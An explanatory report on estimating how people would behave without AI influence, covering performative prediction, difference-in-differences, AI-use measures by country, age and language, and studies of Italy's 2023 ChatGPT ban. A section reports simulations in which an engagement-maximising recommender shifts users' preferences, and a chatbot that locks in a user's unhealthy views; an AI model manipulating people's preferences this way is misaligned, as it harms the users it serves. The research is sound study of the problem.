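# Estimating how people behave without AI influence, from bans, uneven adoption and non-users

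## What is being estimated, and why old records are not enough

The uninfluenced behaviour of a group is what its members would do now if artificial intelligence (AI) systems had not affected them. It matters because many AI systems learn from records of human behaviour, which developers usually treat as evidence of what people want or how they act. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that a person sees, learn from clicks and purchases. Chatbots learn from text that people have written and from people's ratings of earlier answers. But once a system is widely used, the people in the records have already encountered it, and it may have changed some of what they choose, write or believe. Nobody can observe how the same people would have behaved otherwise, so their uninfluenced behaviour has to be estimated.

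### Learning from one's own effects

Machine-learning researchers study a general form of the problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey with the same main title, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome. Their modern examples come from digital platforms. A platform that predicts that a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts an empty road draws drivers onto it, which makes the prediction wrong.

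Standard machine learning assumes that the distribution of data stays the same whatever model a developer builds. Perdomo and colleagues replace this fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The usual response to changing data is to retrain on the newest records. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of visitors would watch a certain video if the platform gave it no prominence, and that every ten percentage points of predicted interest add five points to the share who watch. A platform that starts from the correct prediction of 20% then records 30%. After retraining, the model predicts 30%, and 35% of visitors watch. The next rounds bring 37.5%, then about 39%, and the predicted and actual shares both settle at 40%.

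At 40%, the prediction and the outcome agree. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the data collected there never contradict the model. The figure without influence is still 20%, but it can't be found in the platform's current records. Estimating it would require data collected with no recommendation at all, but after deployment the platform collects data only under the models it runs.

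A good fit between predictions and outcomes also doesn't show that a system has left people's behavior unchanged. A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns a probability of 70%, about 70% turn out as predicted. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can meet a stronger version of this standard, in which the probabilities also hold within subgroups, and still have the highest possible loss on the outcomes it brings about. The predictions come true because people have moved towards them, and the resulting outcomes may be bad.

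With recommender systems, the concern extends from individual clicks to the preferences behind them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users towards those preferences. They simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see, then compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained to plan ahead by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The planning recommender won more engagement, with a total score of 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same choices by the users' initial preferences, the planning recommender scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Engagement figures alone would therefore have favoured the system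 that shifted its users' preferences most. The researchers built the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement, so it shows how this can happen but does not measure how often real platforms do it.

### Old records and drift

An obvious remedy is to use old records of behaviour, from before AI systems could have shaped it. For chatbots, the usual cut-off is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That date suits only chatbots, because recommender systems had already been choosing what people saw for many years. A record of viewing habits from 2021 is therefore free of chatbot influence but heavily affected by the recommender influence that Carroll and colleagues describe.

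Even an old record free of AI influence goes out of date. Prices, laws, fashions and the make-up of the population change, and a survey of students from 2022 describes a group most of whom have since left university. Engineers who work with data streams call any change in the process that generates the data "concept drift". *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) divides it into performative drift, which a deployed model causes through its predictions, and intrinsic drift, which comes from any other source. An estimate of behaviour without AI influence should include only intrinsic drift, so from here on "drift" alone means change over time that would have happened without AI.

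It is hard to tell from data alone whether behaviour changed because of a model's predictions, which is called performative drift, or for some other reason. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that ordinary drift detectors can show that a distribution has changed but cannot identify the cause. They propose a test that a model's operator can run. The operator temporarily stops using the model and assigns predictions to incoming cases in a checkerboard pattern, then swaps the assignments and repeats the cycle. If cases of a certain kind multiply when they are assigned a favourable prediction and stop multiplying after the swap, the predictions are causing the change. In simulated runs without performative drift, the test raised a false alarm 0% to 20% of the time. Outside researchers seldom have the control over predictions that the test requires. A positive result also shows only that a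 system changed behaviour, not what the behaviour was before the change.

Relying on an old record can also harm the people a system serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a user's preferences at one date and then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many later conversations. If the user endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought at that date, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. The paper calls the general effect reward lock-in. A developer who trains on behaviour from 2022 to avoid AI influence runs the same risk, because the training target excludes every change of mind since, including those AI did not cause.

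Old records are free of AI influence but are going out of date, and current data are influenced by AI. A third source is a comparison group of people with little or no exposure to AI, whose behaviour today stands in for the uninfluenced behaviour of others. Exposure means any contact with AI output, whether people use a system themselves or meet its output through other people, text or software. Some groups have little exposure because a government banned a service, a company does not offer it in their country, the systems work poorly in their language, or they never took them up. Their behaviour includes whatever drift has occurred since 2022. However, they differ from the people whose uninfluenced behaviour the researcher wants to estimate, and most of the work is correcting for those differences.

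### Four meanings of "without AI"

At least four quantities pass under the description "behaviour without AI", and they can have quite different values. Take a student who writes essays.

A student who has never been exposed learned to write without a chatbot and has read no text from one. A student who used a chatbot for two years and has just lost access no longer has its help but keeps what she picked up from it, perhaps turns of phrase or a habit of making outlines. She may also be out of practice and so write worse essays this month than a student who never had the tool. A student with low exposure uses a chatbot now and then, or never uses one but reads the work of classmates who do. In the last case, a society in which AI did not exist, a student's teachers would set different assignments, her future employers would look for different skills, and her classmates would write differently.

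Strictly speaking, uninfluenced behaviour is how the group would act in that last case, because it is the only one in which every route of influence is closed. A comparison group can at best approximate the behaviour of people who were never exposed to AI output. That behaviour can still differ from uninfluenced behaviour, because AI also affects people who have no contact with its output, as when an employer stops hiring junior staff and young people choose other courses. The difference may be small for taste in music, but for job applications it could easily be most of the total effect.

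The theoretical work mostly leaves out the difference between losing access to AI and never having had it. In the basic framework of Perdomo and colleagues, the distribution map is stateless, so deploying a given model always yields the same data, whatever came before. Carroll and colleagues make a similar simplification in a small example from their 2024 paper. An AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in an influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. This simplification is harmless for studying incentives, but it is a strong assumption about people, since a person who has come to believe a conspiracy theory does not usually stop believing it when the videos stop. Anyone who uses a ban to estimate uninfluenced behaviour relies on some version of this assumption.

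The four sources of comparison groups differ in which quantity they can supply:

| Source | What it can show | Main obstacle to showing more |
|---|---|---|
| A ban, such as Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 | Behaviour of people who have just lost access | Habits from earlier use; use that continues despite the ban |
| A country where the service is not offered | Low exposure, and close to no exposure where few people get round the restriction | Virtual private networks (VPNs), substitute products, imported text and software |
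| A language in which AI works poorly | Low exposure | Many speakers also use a better-served language |
| People who do not use AI in a country where others do | Low exposure: no use, but contact through other people | They chose not to use it and may differ in other ways |

A ban can also provide some evidence about people who had not yet started using the service when the ban began, but little has changed for them, and they are really non-users. An unserved country is the closest to a society without AI, because its schools, employers and newspapers, as well as its citizens, have had less access. But it still trades with countries that have AI, and its people read and watch what those countries produce, so no source in the table gives the fourth quantity directly.

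### Natural preference shifts

Carroll and colleagues faced the same question of definition with recommender systems. They wanted to penalise a recommender for changing its users' preferences, but preferences change anyway, and a penalty on all change would reward a system for preventing it. So they list "safe shifts", which are changes in preference that the designer has some reason to trust. The list defines a trust region, and they penalise a recommender for leading users away from it. To measure the distance, they take the items a user chose under the recommender and score them twice, once by the preferences the user developed under it and once by the preferences the user would have had under a safe shift. If the items score well on the first and badly on the second, the recommender has probably created the preferences it satisfies.

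One candidate for a safe preference shift is no shift at all, with the user's initial preferences as the standard. This amounts to using an old record, and Carroll and colleagues call it very crude. Their better candidate is the natural preference shift, defined as how preferences would evolve if the user were "omniscient" and fully in charge of the process, with direct access to all content and the capacity to take it in. They present this as an idealised notion that is impractical because no such user exists to provide data. Instead, they use a recommender that picks items at random, which at least removes the influence of the recommender's own objective.

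The substitute worked in simulation. Adding the penalty to a planning recommender reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, but raised its score by the users' initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21 and its score by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations from −1.09 to 4.57. The researchers note that a list of safe shifts will never be complete, so the penalty also applies to harmless changes.

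The omniscient user doesn't match any of the four quantities above, because such a person would be better informed than anyone who has ever lived, with or without AI. The definition also depends on a judgement about which changes of mind are legitimate, which an estimate of uninfluenced behaviour does not need. People without AI take bad advice from relatives, believe advertisements and follow fashions, and all of that belongs in the estimate. Whether a developer should want a system to learn from it is a separate question. The random recommender is closer to a comparison group, but its users still see a short machine-made list, and their preferences are inferred using a model of how users choose. With a comparison group, a researcher can record what real people do.

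### Difference-in-differences

The simplest way to use a comparison group is to report its behaviour directly. This fails if the groups already differed before AI arrived, as they nearly always did. Economists have a standard way to deal with such differences when they can find a natural experiment, an event or rule outside the researcher's control that exposes some people to something and not others. In 2014, for example, some US states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and others did not. Researchers could follow both sets of states before and after the expansion.

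The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular research design of its kind. The figures below, which are invented, give the share of adults who turn first to another person with a personal problem, in a country where chatbots are common and in one where almost nobody has access to them.

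| | Exposed country | Comparison country |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before chatbots | 60% | 40% |
| 2026 | 45% | 36% |
| Change | −15 points | −4 points |

With E for the exposed country and C for the comparison country, the two-by-two formula is:

effect of AI = (E in 2026 − E in 2022) − (C in 2026 − C in 2022)

The share fell by 15 points in the exposed country and by 4 points where there was almost no AI. The estimated effect of AI is therefore −15 − (−4) = −11 points, and we attribute the other 4 points to drift.

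*Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (Callaway, 2022) sets out what this step requires. The effect on the exposed group is its actual change minus the change it would have undergone without exposure. Only the actual change is on record, so the researcher assumes parallel trends, meaning that without exposure the average change in the exposed group would have equalled the average change in the comparison group. The starting levels need not match, so the 20-point gap between the example countries in 2022 is not a problem. In the model that economists usually give as the justification, each person's unexposed behaviour is the sum of a fixed personal component, a component for the date that is common to everyone, and chance. Permanent differences between the countries therefore cancel when the researcher takes changes, but differences that develop over the period do not. If the comparison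 country went through an economic crisis between 2022 and 2026, the estimate would include the crisis's effect on whom people confide in as if it were drift that both countries shared.

No one can directly test the parallel trends assumption for the period after a policy takes effect. *Estimating treatment effects with a unified semi-parametric difference-in-differences approach* (2025) applies the method to the Medicaid expansion, and explains that the assumption concerns the change from 2013 to 2014 without the expansion, which can't be observed because the expansion took place. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. In another Medicaid study, *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* (2026), the share of people without insurance moved almost identically in the two sets of states shortly before the expansion, with gaps of 0.04 to 0.20 percentage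 points. From 2008 to 2012, around the Great Recession, the gaps reached nearly 2 points. The early divergence did not affect that study's result, because the calculation did not use those years. But it shows that two groups can move together in one period and apart in another, and a comparison that starts from 2022 now has to span almost four years. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2024), in *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data*, consider it unlikely that parallel trends would hold over any extended period for a large number of units.

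The parallel-trends assumption has two further weaknesses that matter for human behaviour, both discussed in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (Renson, Dukes and Shahn, 2025). First, it depends on the scale of measurement. In the example, the comparison country fell by 4 points, which is also a tenth of its starting level. A researcher would predict 56% for the exposed country without AI if they expected equal changes in points, but 54% if they expected equal proportional changes. The data for the two dates do not show which is right. Second, Renson and colleagues advise strong doubt about parallel trends wherever earlier outcomes cause later ones. This is true of habits, which make up much of the behaviour AI systems learn from. For example, a person who confided in a friend last year is more likely to do so this year because of it.

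Published studies nearly always use this machinery to find the effect. Arkhangelsky and Imbens note that most recent work concerns the average effect on the units that received the treatment, during the time that they received it. The Medicaid paper from 2025, for instance, reports that the expansion raised the average CD4 count, a measure of immune health, by 41.1 cells per cubic millimetre among people entering HIV care in the states that expanded. The average that those patients would have had without the expansion is only a step on the way. For uninfluenced behaviour that step is the answer. Callaway gives it in a version of the method that first fills in the missing unexposed outcome:

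uninfluenced level in 2026 = E in 2022 + (C in 2026 − C in 2022)

In the example, this gives 60 + (36 − 40) = 56%. The old record alone would have given 60%, current data from the exposed country 45%, and the comparison country's unadjusted figure 36%. A published estimate of the effect also works if it covers the same people, date and measure. Subtracting it from the exposed group's current figure gives 45 − (−11) = 56%.

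Estimating how people would behave without an influence requires more accuracy than studying its effects, where establishing the direction is often enough. The 2026 Medicaid study found that the expansion reduced the share of uninsured people, even if the trends afterwards had diverged by five times the largest gap seen just before it. That gap was 0.20 percentage points, so the divergence would be a full percentage point. An error of that size wouldn't change the finding that coverage improved, but it would make any estimate of the share of people who would otherwise have been uninsured wrong by the same amount.

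## Measuring who is exposed, by country, age and language

AI users in a comparison group are one source of this kind of error. Suppose that using a chatbot lowers the share of people who turn first to another person with a problem by 20 points. The estimate will then be 1 point too low if 5% of the comparison group use chatbots, and 6 points too low if 30% do, even if the users influence nobody else. So before calling a group unexposed, a researcher needs to know how many of the particular people they will study use AI. The available measures often give different figures, and they cover only direct use, not indirect contact with AI output.

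### How Microsoft estimates AI use

Microsoft's AI User Share is the measure with the widest coverage. It estimates the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request) in each of 147 economies. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

The researchers start from telemetry, the usage data that Windows computers send to Microsoft unless the user opts out. They use it to calculate the share of Windows users who visited any of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, as well as services used mainly in one country, such as Russia's GigaChat and China's ERNIE Bot. They exclude anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because someone who rarely uses the computer may be using AI on another device. Since this threshold applies to computer use rather than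 AI use, a single visit to a chatbot counts as much as daily use, as Forsal.pl notes in *Sztuczna inteligencja*.

In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users opt out of sending data. There the researchers blend the country's own figure with the global average:

adjusted share = w × (country's share) + (1 − w) × (global average share)

The weight w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the global average opt-in rate, and it is 1 for any country above that average. If 30% of Windows users in an invented country visit AI services, the global average is 20% and the country's opt-in rate is half the global one, its adjusted share is 25%. Blending makes the estimates more stable, but it also pulls unusual countries towards the global average, so the formula would give this country 10% even if nobody there used AI.

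The next correction is for people who have no computer. Misra and colleagues count active Windows devices, divide by Windows' market share to estimate the total number of PCs and tablets, and divide again by the working-age population. They then rescale these per-person figures into factors, with 0.1 for the country with the fewest devices per person and 1 for a country at the 90th percentile. Multiplying by a factor of 0.4 reduces the invented country's 25% to 10%. They set the minimum at 0.1 because estimates for countries with very few devices would otherwise be unrealistically low. This is reasonable for a world map, but it means that estimates for the lowest-ranked countries, where a researcher would look for unexposed people, depend partly on a number they chose.

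Last come phones, which the logs do not cover. The researchers multiply the desktop figure by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, so a ratio of 1.5 gives the invented country a mobile share of 15%. They add the two shares and subtract their product, to avoid counting people twice:

10% + 15% − (10% × 15%) = 23.5%

The subtraction treats desktop and mobile use as independent. People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone as well, so the final figure is slightly too high. The estimate also assumes that AI has the same balance of mobile and desktop use as the web in general. This is a bigger worry, and Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is difficult to validate. More than half of the 23.5% in this example are phone users whom nobody observed.

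### Current levels and thin data

The first-quarter figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second-quarter figures come from press accounts of Microsoft's next report. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* is the source for the United States and South Korea, and Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) is the source for the rest.

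| | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |

No country was at zero in the full table that Misra and colleagues published for the first half of 2025. The lowest figure was Cambodia's 4.6%. Among countries with their own estimates, the next lowest were Cuba and Uzbekistan, both at 5.7%.

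Many of the other low figures are regional averages rather than national figures. Where the logs contained too little traffic, the researchers pooled neighbouring countries and gave each the same share. They did this for 36 of the 147 economies, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Burundi, Ethiopia, Somalia, Uganda and four other countries all have a share of 6.37%, and Nigeria has the same 8.71% as Niger, a much poorer neighbour. A researcher can't use these figures to choose between two countries in one region.

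Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China, and all three appear to have little AI use. China's figure was 16.4% in the first quarter, but Forsal.pl notes that official Chinese statistics had earlier put use much higher. Microsoft does not yet count some newer AI services and expects wider coverage in its next report to raise China's rate in particular, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The measurements also capture Apple devices only in part, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*.

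The measure also does not count AI built into other software. It is based on visits to named services, so reading a machine-written summary above search results or accepting a suggested reply in an email program does not count as AI use. This is a serious omission for the study of influence, because people can see a lot of AI output this way without ever opening a chatbot.

### Internet users and whole populations

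Most behavioural data that AI developers collect come from people who are online. Misra and colleagues therefore provide a second figure that is often more relevant, the AI User Share divided by the share of the population with internet access. The two can differ widely, as these figures for the first half of 2025 show:

| Country | Share of people aged 15 to 64 | Share of the connected population |
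|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| Zambia | 11.7% | 34.1% |
| Uzbekistan | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Uganda (regional average) | 6.4% | 66.1% |

Thailand and Pakistan have equally low exposure in the first column, but a researcher collecting social media posts would be sampling a population in which one person in ten uses AI in Thailand and one in three in Pakistan. Across the 111 countries with their own estimates, AI users made up 17% of the working-age population, compared with 9% in the 15 of those countries with the least internet access. Among people who were online, however, the share was higher in those 15 countries (23%) than in the others (20%). Poor internet access keeps many people away from AI, but it also keeps them out of the online records researchers would use. A low national figure is therefore much more useful when nearly everyone is online, as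 in Thailand or Uzbekistan.

Uganda's 66.1% is best ignored. It comes from dividing an average for eight countries by Uganda's own very low rate of internet access, so a small error in either number changes the result a lot.

People also use AI for different things in different countries, so exposure depends on the behaviour being studied. Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* reports an analysis of conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, for the second quarter of 2026. In the Global South, questions about schoolwork were 32.3% more common than the world average, while people in the Global North more often asked for advice or researched purchases. A Global South country with moderate overall use may therefore be a poor place to find student essays free of AI influence, but a better one for studying how people shop without it.

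### Surveys and Anthropic's index

Statistical offices measure AI use more directly, by asking people. In the 2025 survey by Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, 32.7% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, as had 64% of those aged 16 to 24. Surveys don't need to be scaled from computers to phones, but they depend on respondents remembering what they used and recognising it as AI, which is least likely when the AI is part of a familiar program. Eurostat's average also includes people aged 65 to 74, whom Microsoft leaves out and who use AI much less, so it would differ from Microsoft's figure even if both were free of error.

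A 35-country survey of European workers found much lower use, at 12% overall, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. But Bosnia-Herzegovina's AI User Share for the first half of 2025 was 18.2%, more than six times the survey figure and above the world average of about 15%. Judged by the survey alone, it would be among the best comparison countries in Europe.

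Both numbers could be roughly right. A survey of workers excludes students, who are among the heaviest users, and if its questions cover only work, it also misses personal use. Microsoft's number includes students and personal use, but it also includes a large allowance for phones that may be wrong for Bosnia. The survey is the better guide for a study of how Bosnian employees write reports at work. Someone studying how Bosnian teenagers write or whom they confide in should assume substantial exposure until a survey of teenagers shows otherwise.

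Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, publishes a usage index that divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal. The index measures the volume of use, not the number of users, so a few thousand programmers who work with Claude all day can raise it more than a far larger number of people who ask a question once a week. It also covers only one company's product, so a country whose people prefer ChatGPT or a local service will score low however much AI they use. A high value is therefore fair evidence that a country is exposed to AI, but a low value is hardly any evidence that it isn't.

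### Age

Differences by age within rich countries are as large as the differences between rich and poor countries. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) reports 2025 figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea as well as much of Europe. Across the OECD, 37% of individuals used generative AI, including 68% of those aged 16 to 24 but only 14% of those aged 55 to 74.

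The figure for older people is close to Microsoft's estimate for the whole Global South, though the two methods are not strictly comparable. Lack of internet access explains little of this low use, because 87% of the older group were online in 2025. Older people in rich countries therefore leave many records of their behaviour but seldom use AI, a combination that is uncommon elsewhere. Microsoft's measure leaves out the oldest of them because it stops at age 64. Misra and colleagues justify this limit by citing a Pew Research Center finding, published in early 2024, that only 6% of Americans aged 65 and over had tried ChatGPT.

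A national average can also understate how many young people use AI. Young people in the OECD are about 1.8 times as likely to use AI as the whole population. If the same ratio held in a country with an average of 15%, about 28% of its young people would be users. A researcher who wants a comparison group for students needs figures on students, or at least on their age group, but many countries with low averages have no such figures.

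### Language

AI adoption is about half as high in countries where people mainly speak languages that are rare in AI training data. Language probably explains some of this gap, since a chatbot that makes mistakes in someone's first language is less useful to them. But it can't explain all of it, because many of these countries are also poor, and Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and income per person (1 would mean that the richer of two countries always had the higher share).

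Better evidence on whether language affects AI use comes from languages in which the models improved. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. GPT-4o later scored 80% and 89%, and GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version of the test. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, AI User Share grew by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, compared with about 18% worldwide. Microsoft connects the Korean rise to the release of GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean. This evidence is more persuasive than a comparison of rich and poor countries, because neither Japan nor South Korea became much richer or better connected in that time. However, GPT-5 also improved in other ways and Japan was introducing new national AI policies, which may explain some of the growth.

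Nearly all of these figures describe countries, but a researcher who uses language to find a comparison group needs figures for speakers of each language. IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026) puts South Africa's AI use at 23.1% in the first quarter of 2026, well above the world average, but also describes the neglect of African languages in AI systems as a barrier to adoption. Many South Africans can use a chatbot in English and then write to their families in Zulu or Xhosa. Text in a poorly served language may therefore come from people with very little exposure to AI or from bilingual people with a lot of it, and the national average does not show which.

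### Sorting candidate groups

It makes sense to check the quality of measurement first, because a low figure based on little data is weak evidence of low exposure. The next thing to check is direct AI use among the people who will supply the data, such as internet users, employees or teenagers. None of these sources measures indirect contact, but it can be roughly estimated from the level of AI use in the surrounding population and how much foreign text and software the group's members encounter. The ratings below are judgements based on these factors.

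| Candidate group | Direct use | Indirect contact | Quality of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users in Uzbekistan | About 6% in early 2025 | Low within the country; some through imported text and software | Moderate: a national estimate, but one that extrapolates to phones |
| Internet users in Pakistan | About 33% in early 2025 | High online, lower elsewhere | Moderate, for the same reason |
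| People aged 15 to 64 in Uganda | About 6%, as a regional average | Probably low outside the cities | Poor: one figure for eight countries |
| People aged 15 to 64 in Russia | About 8% in early 2025 | Unknown | Poor: limited telemetry |
| Workers in Bosnia-Herzegovina | Under 3% in a survey of workers | Moderate: perhaps 18% of working-age people use AI | Mixed: the sources measure different things |
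| People aged 55 to 74 in the OECD | 14% in 2025 | High, through younger relatives, colleagues and the media | Good for direct use, apart from AI inside other software |

Uganda and Russia may be good comparison countries, but a researcher would need to run a local survey before relying on either. Among the other groups, internet users in Uzbekistan have the lowest combined exposure, although the country's AI use grew by about a quarter between early 2025 and early 2026, according to Microsoft's data. Older people in OECD countries have more contact with AI, but they live under the same laws and prices as the younger people whose uninfluenced behaviour a researcher might want to estimate, and often speak the same language. They would suit a study of something people mostly do alone, such as keeping a diary, better than a study of opinions or vocabulary, which people pick up from one another.

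## Using a temporary ban: Italy and ChatGPT in 2023

Low exposure to AI usually has long-standing causes, such as income, age or language. A ban cuts exposure on a known date, among people who would otherwise have kept using the service. Italians lost access to ChatGPT this way for four weeks in the spring of 2023. ChatGPT had been public for only four months, and both the model and people's habits have changed a great deal since, so the ban is now a historical case. But Italian programmers left daily records of their work throughout the ban, which two research teams have used to estimate how losing ChatGPT affected that work.

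### How access ended and returned

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, issued an urgent order temporarily restricting OpenAI's processing of Italian users' personal data. In a press release reprinted by VareseNews (2023), the authority cited a data breach on 20 March that affected users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. It also objected that OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected and had no legal basis for its practices. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two further grounds for the order, that ChatGPT gave out inaccurate personal data and that it had no age check although OpenAI intended the service for people over 13.

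OpenAI itself blocked access to ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a legal information service of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The order did not forbid people there to use ChatGPT. The block applied only to ChatGPT and only to connections from Italy, so people could still use another company's AI system, or reach ChatGPT through a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

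OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then listed nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April. They included a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, a tool for objecting to that use, and an age check for users connecting from Italy. If OpenAI complied, the authority would suspend its order. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

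The ban is a reasonable natural experiment because the authority imposed it over privacy, not in response to anything Italian programmers were doing. Its main weakness is that from mid-April, Italians could expect ChatGPT to return within weeks, so some may have put tasks off rather than learn to do them unaided.

### Three studies of Italian programmers

All three studies use data from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub records the time of every public action, and many users state their country. The relevant actions are commits (saved changes to code), pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) and releases (finished versions that others can download). Each study uses difference-in-differences to compare Italian programmers, who lost access to ChatGPT, with programmers in nearby European countries, who kept it.

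Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported their results in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* while the ban was still in force. They recorded whether each of 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France made a release on a given day. In the first two working days of the ban, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. That is half the average of 2.4%, which gives the paper's headline figure of a 50% fall in output. Users without an affiliation showed no clear change, and neither did three broader measures of activity in either group. The fall in releases had disappeared by the third working day.

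The 50% figure rests on very few events. About 960 of the Italians listed an affiliation, so a fall of 1.2 points over two days amounts to roughly 23 fewer occasions on which someone made a release. The 95% margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that programmers lost the time looking for ways round the ban. If so, the figure is weak evidence of how people code without ChatGPT, because it mostly reflects time spent trying to regain access.

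Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed 36,358 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after, and recorded whether each user produced any output each day. Output now included commits, releases, closed pull requests and closed issues (reported problems marked as settled). Across all users, they found no clear change in output. Among the less experienced half, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, the daily chance of producing something rose by 1.9 percentage points from an average of 23.4%. A measure of quality, based on whether projects accepted users' pull requests, rose by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.6%.

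Kreitmeir and Raschky's explanation is that ChatGPT gave inexperienced programmers code with errors they struggled to find and fix, so they worked better without it. They acknowledge that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. But the evidence for the rise in output is weak. A study that tests many outcomes will find some apparent effects by chance. After correcting for this, they found about an 18% chance of seeing a rise in output this large if the ban had no effect.

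The rise in quality remained after that correction, but part of it may be a return to normal after a low week. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation as if the ban had begun a week earlier. The quality measure fell by 0.6 points among less experienced Italians, although they could still use ChatGPT. That low week is the "before" week in the real comparison.

In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) covered a much longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Their data include 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They measured productivity as each user's weekly total of new projects, commits and pull requests. To make the groups more alike, they matched Italians with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. They then estimated the ratio of Italian productivity during the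 ban to what it would have been if it had changed as it did in France and Portugal.

The ratio was 0.936, a fall of 6.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 10%. Among novices, the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, productivity fell by 15.2%. More experienced users showed no clear change. The number of programming languages that users tried for the first time also fell, by 8.4%, although the evidence for this is weaker.

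| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban behind the main result | Two working days | Four working days | Four weeks |
| Measure | Any release that day | Any output that day | Number of contributions that week |
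| Main result | About 50% fewer releases, affiliated users only | No clear change in output overall | 6.4% fall |
| Less experienced users | No clear change in releases among newer affiliated accounts | More output | 15.2% fall |

### Why the results differ

Bonabi and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2024 paper mainly to its short window. They argue that software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days can miss the effects of losing a tool. But their own results don't fit this explanation. They found a larger fall in the first week of the ban (8.7%) than over the whole month, and that week contains the same four working days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall.

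The difference in measures probably explains more. Suppose a programmer normally makes five commits a day, four days a week, and makes three a day during the ban. She still produces something on all four days, so the main measure in the 2024 paper shows no change, while a weekly count falls by 40%. This can't be the whole explanation either, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, and the less experienced users still did better. The two papers also define inexperienced users differently. In the 2024 paper they are half of all users, including people who had been on GitHub for six years, whereas Bonabi's novices are the newest quarter.

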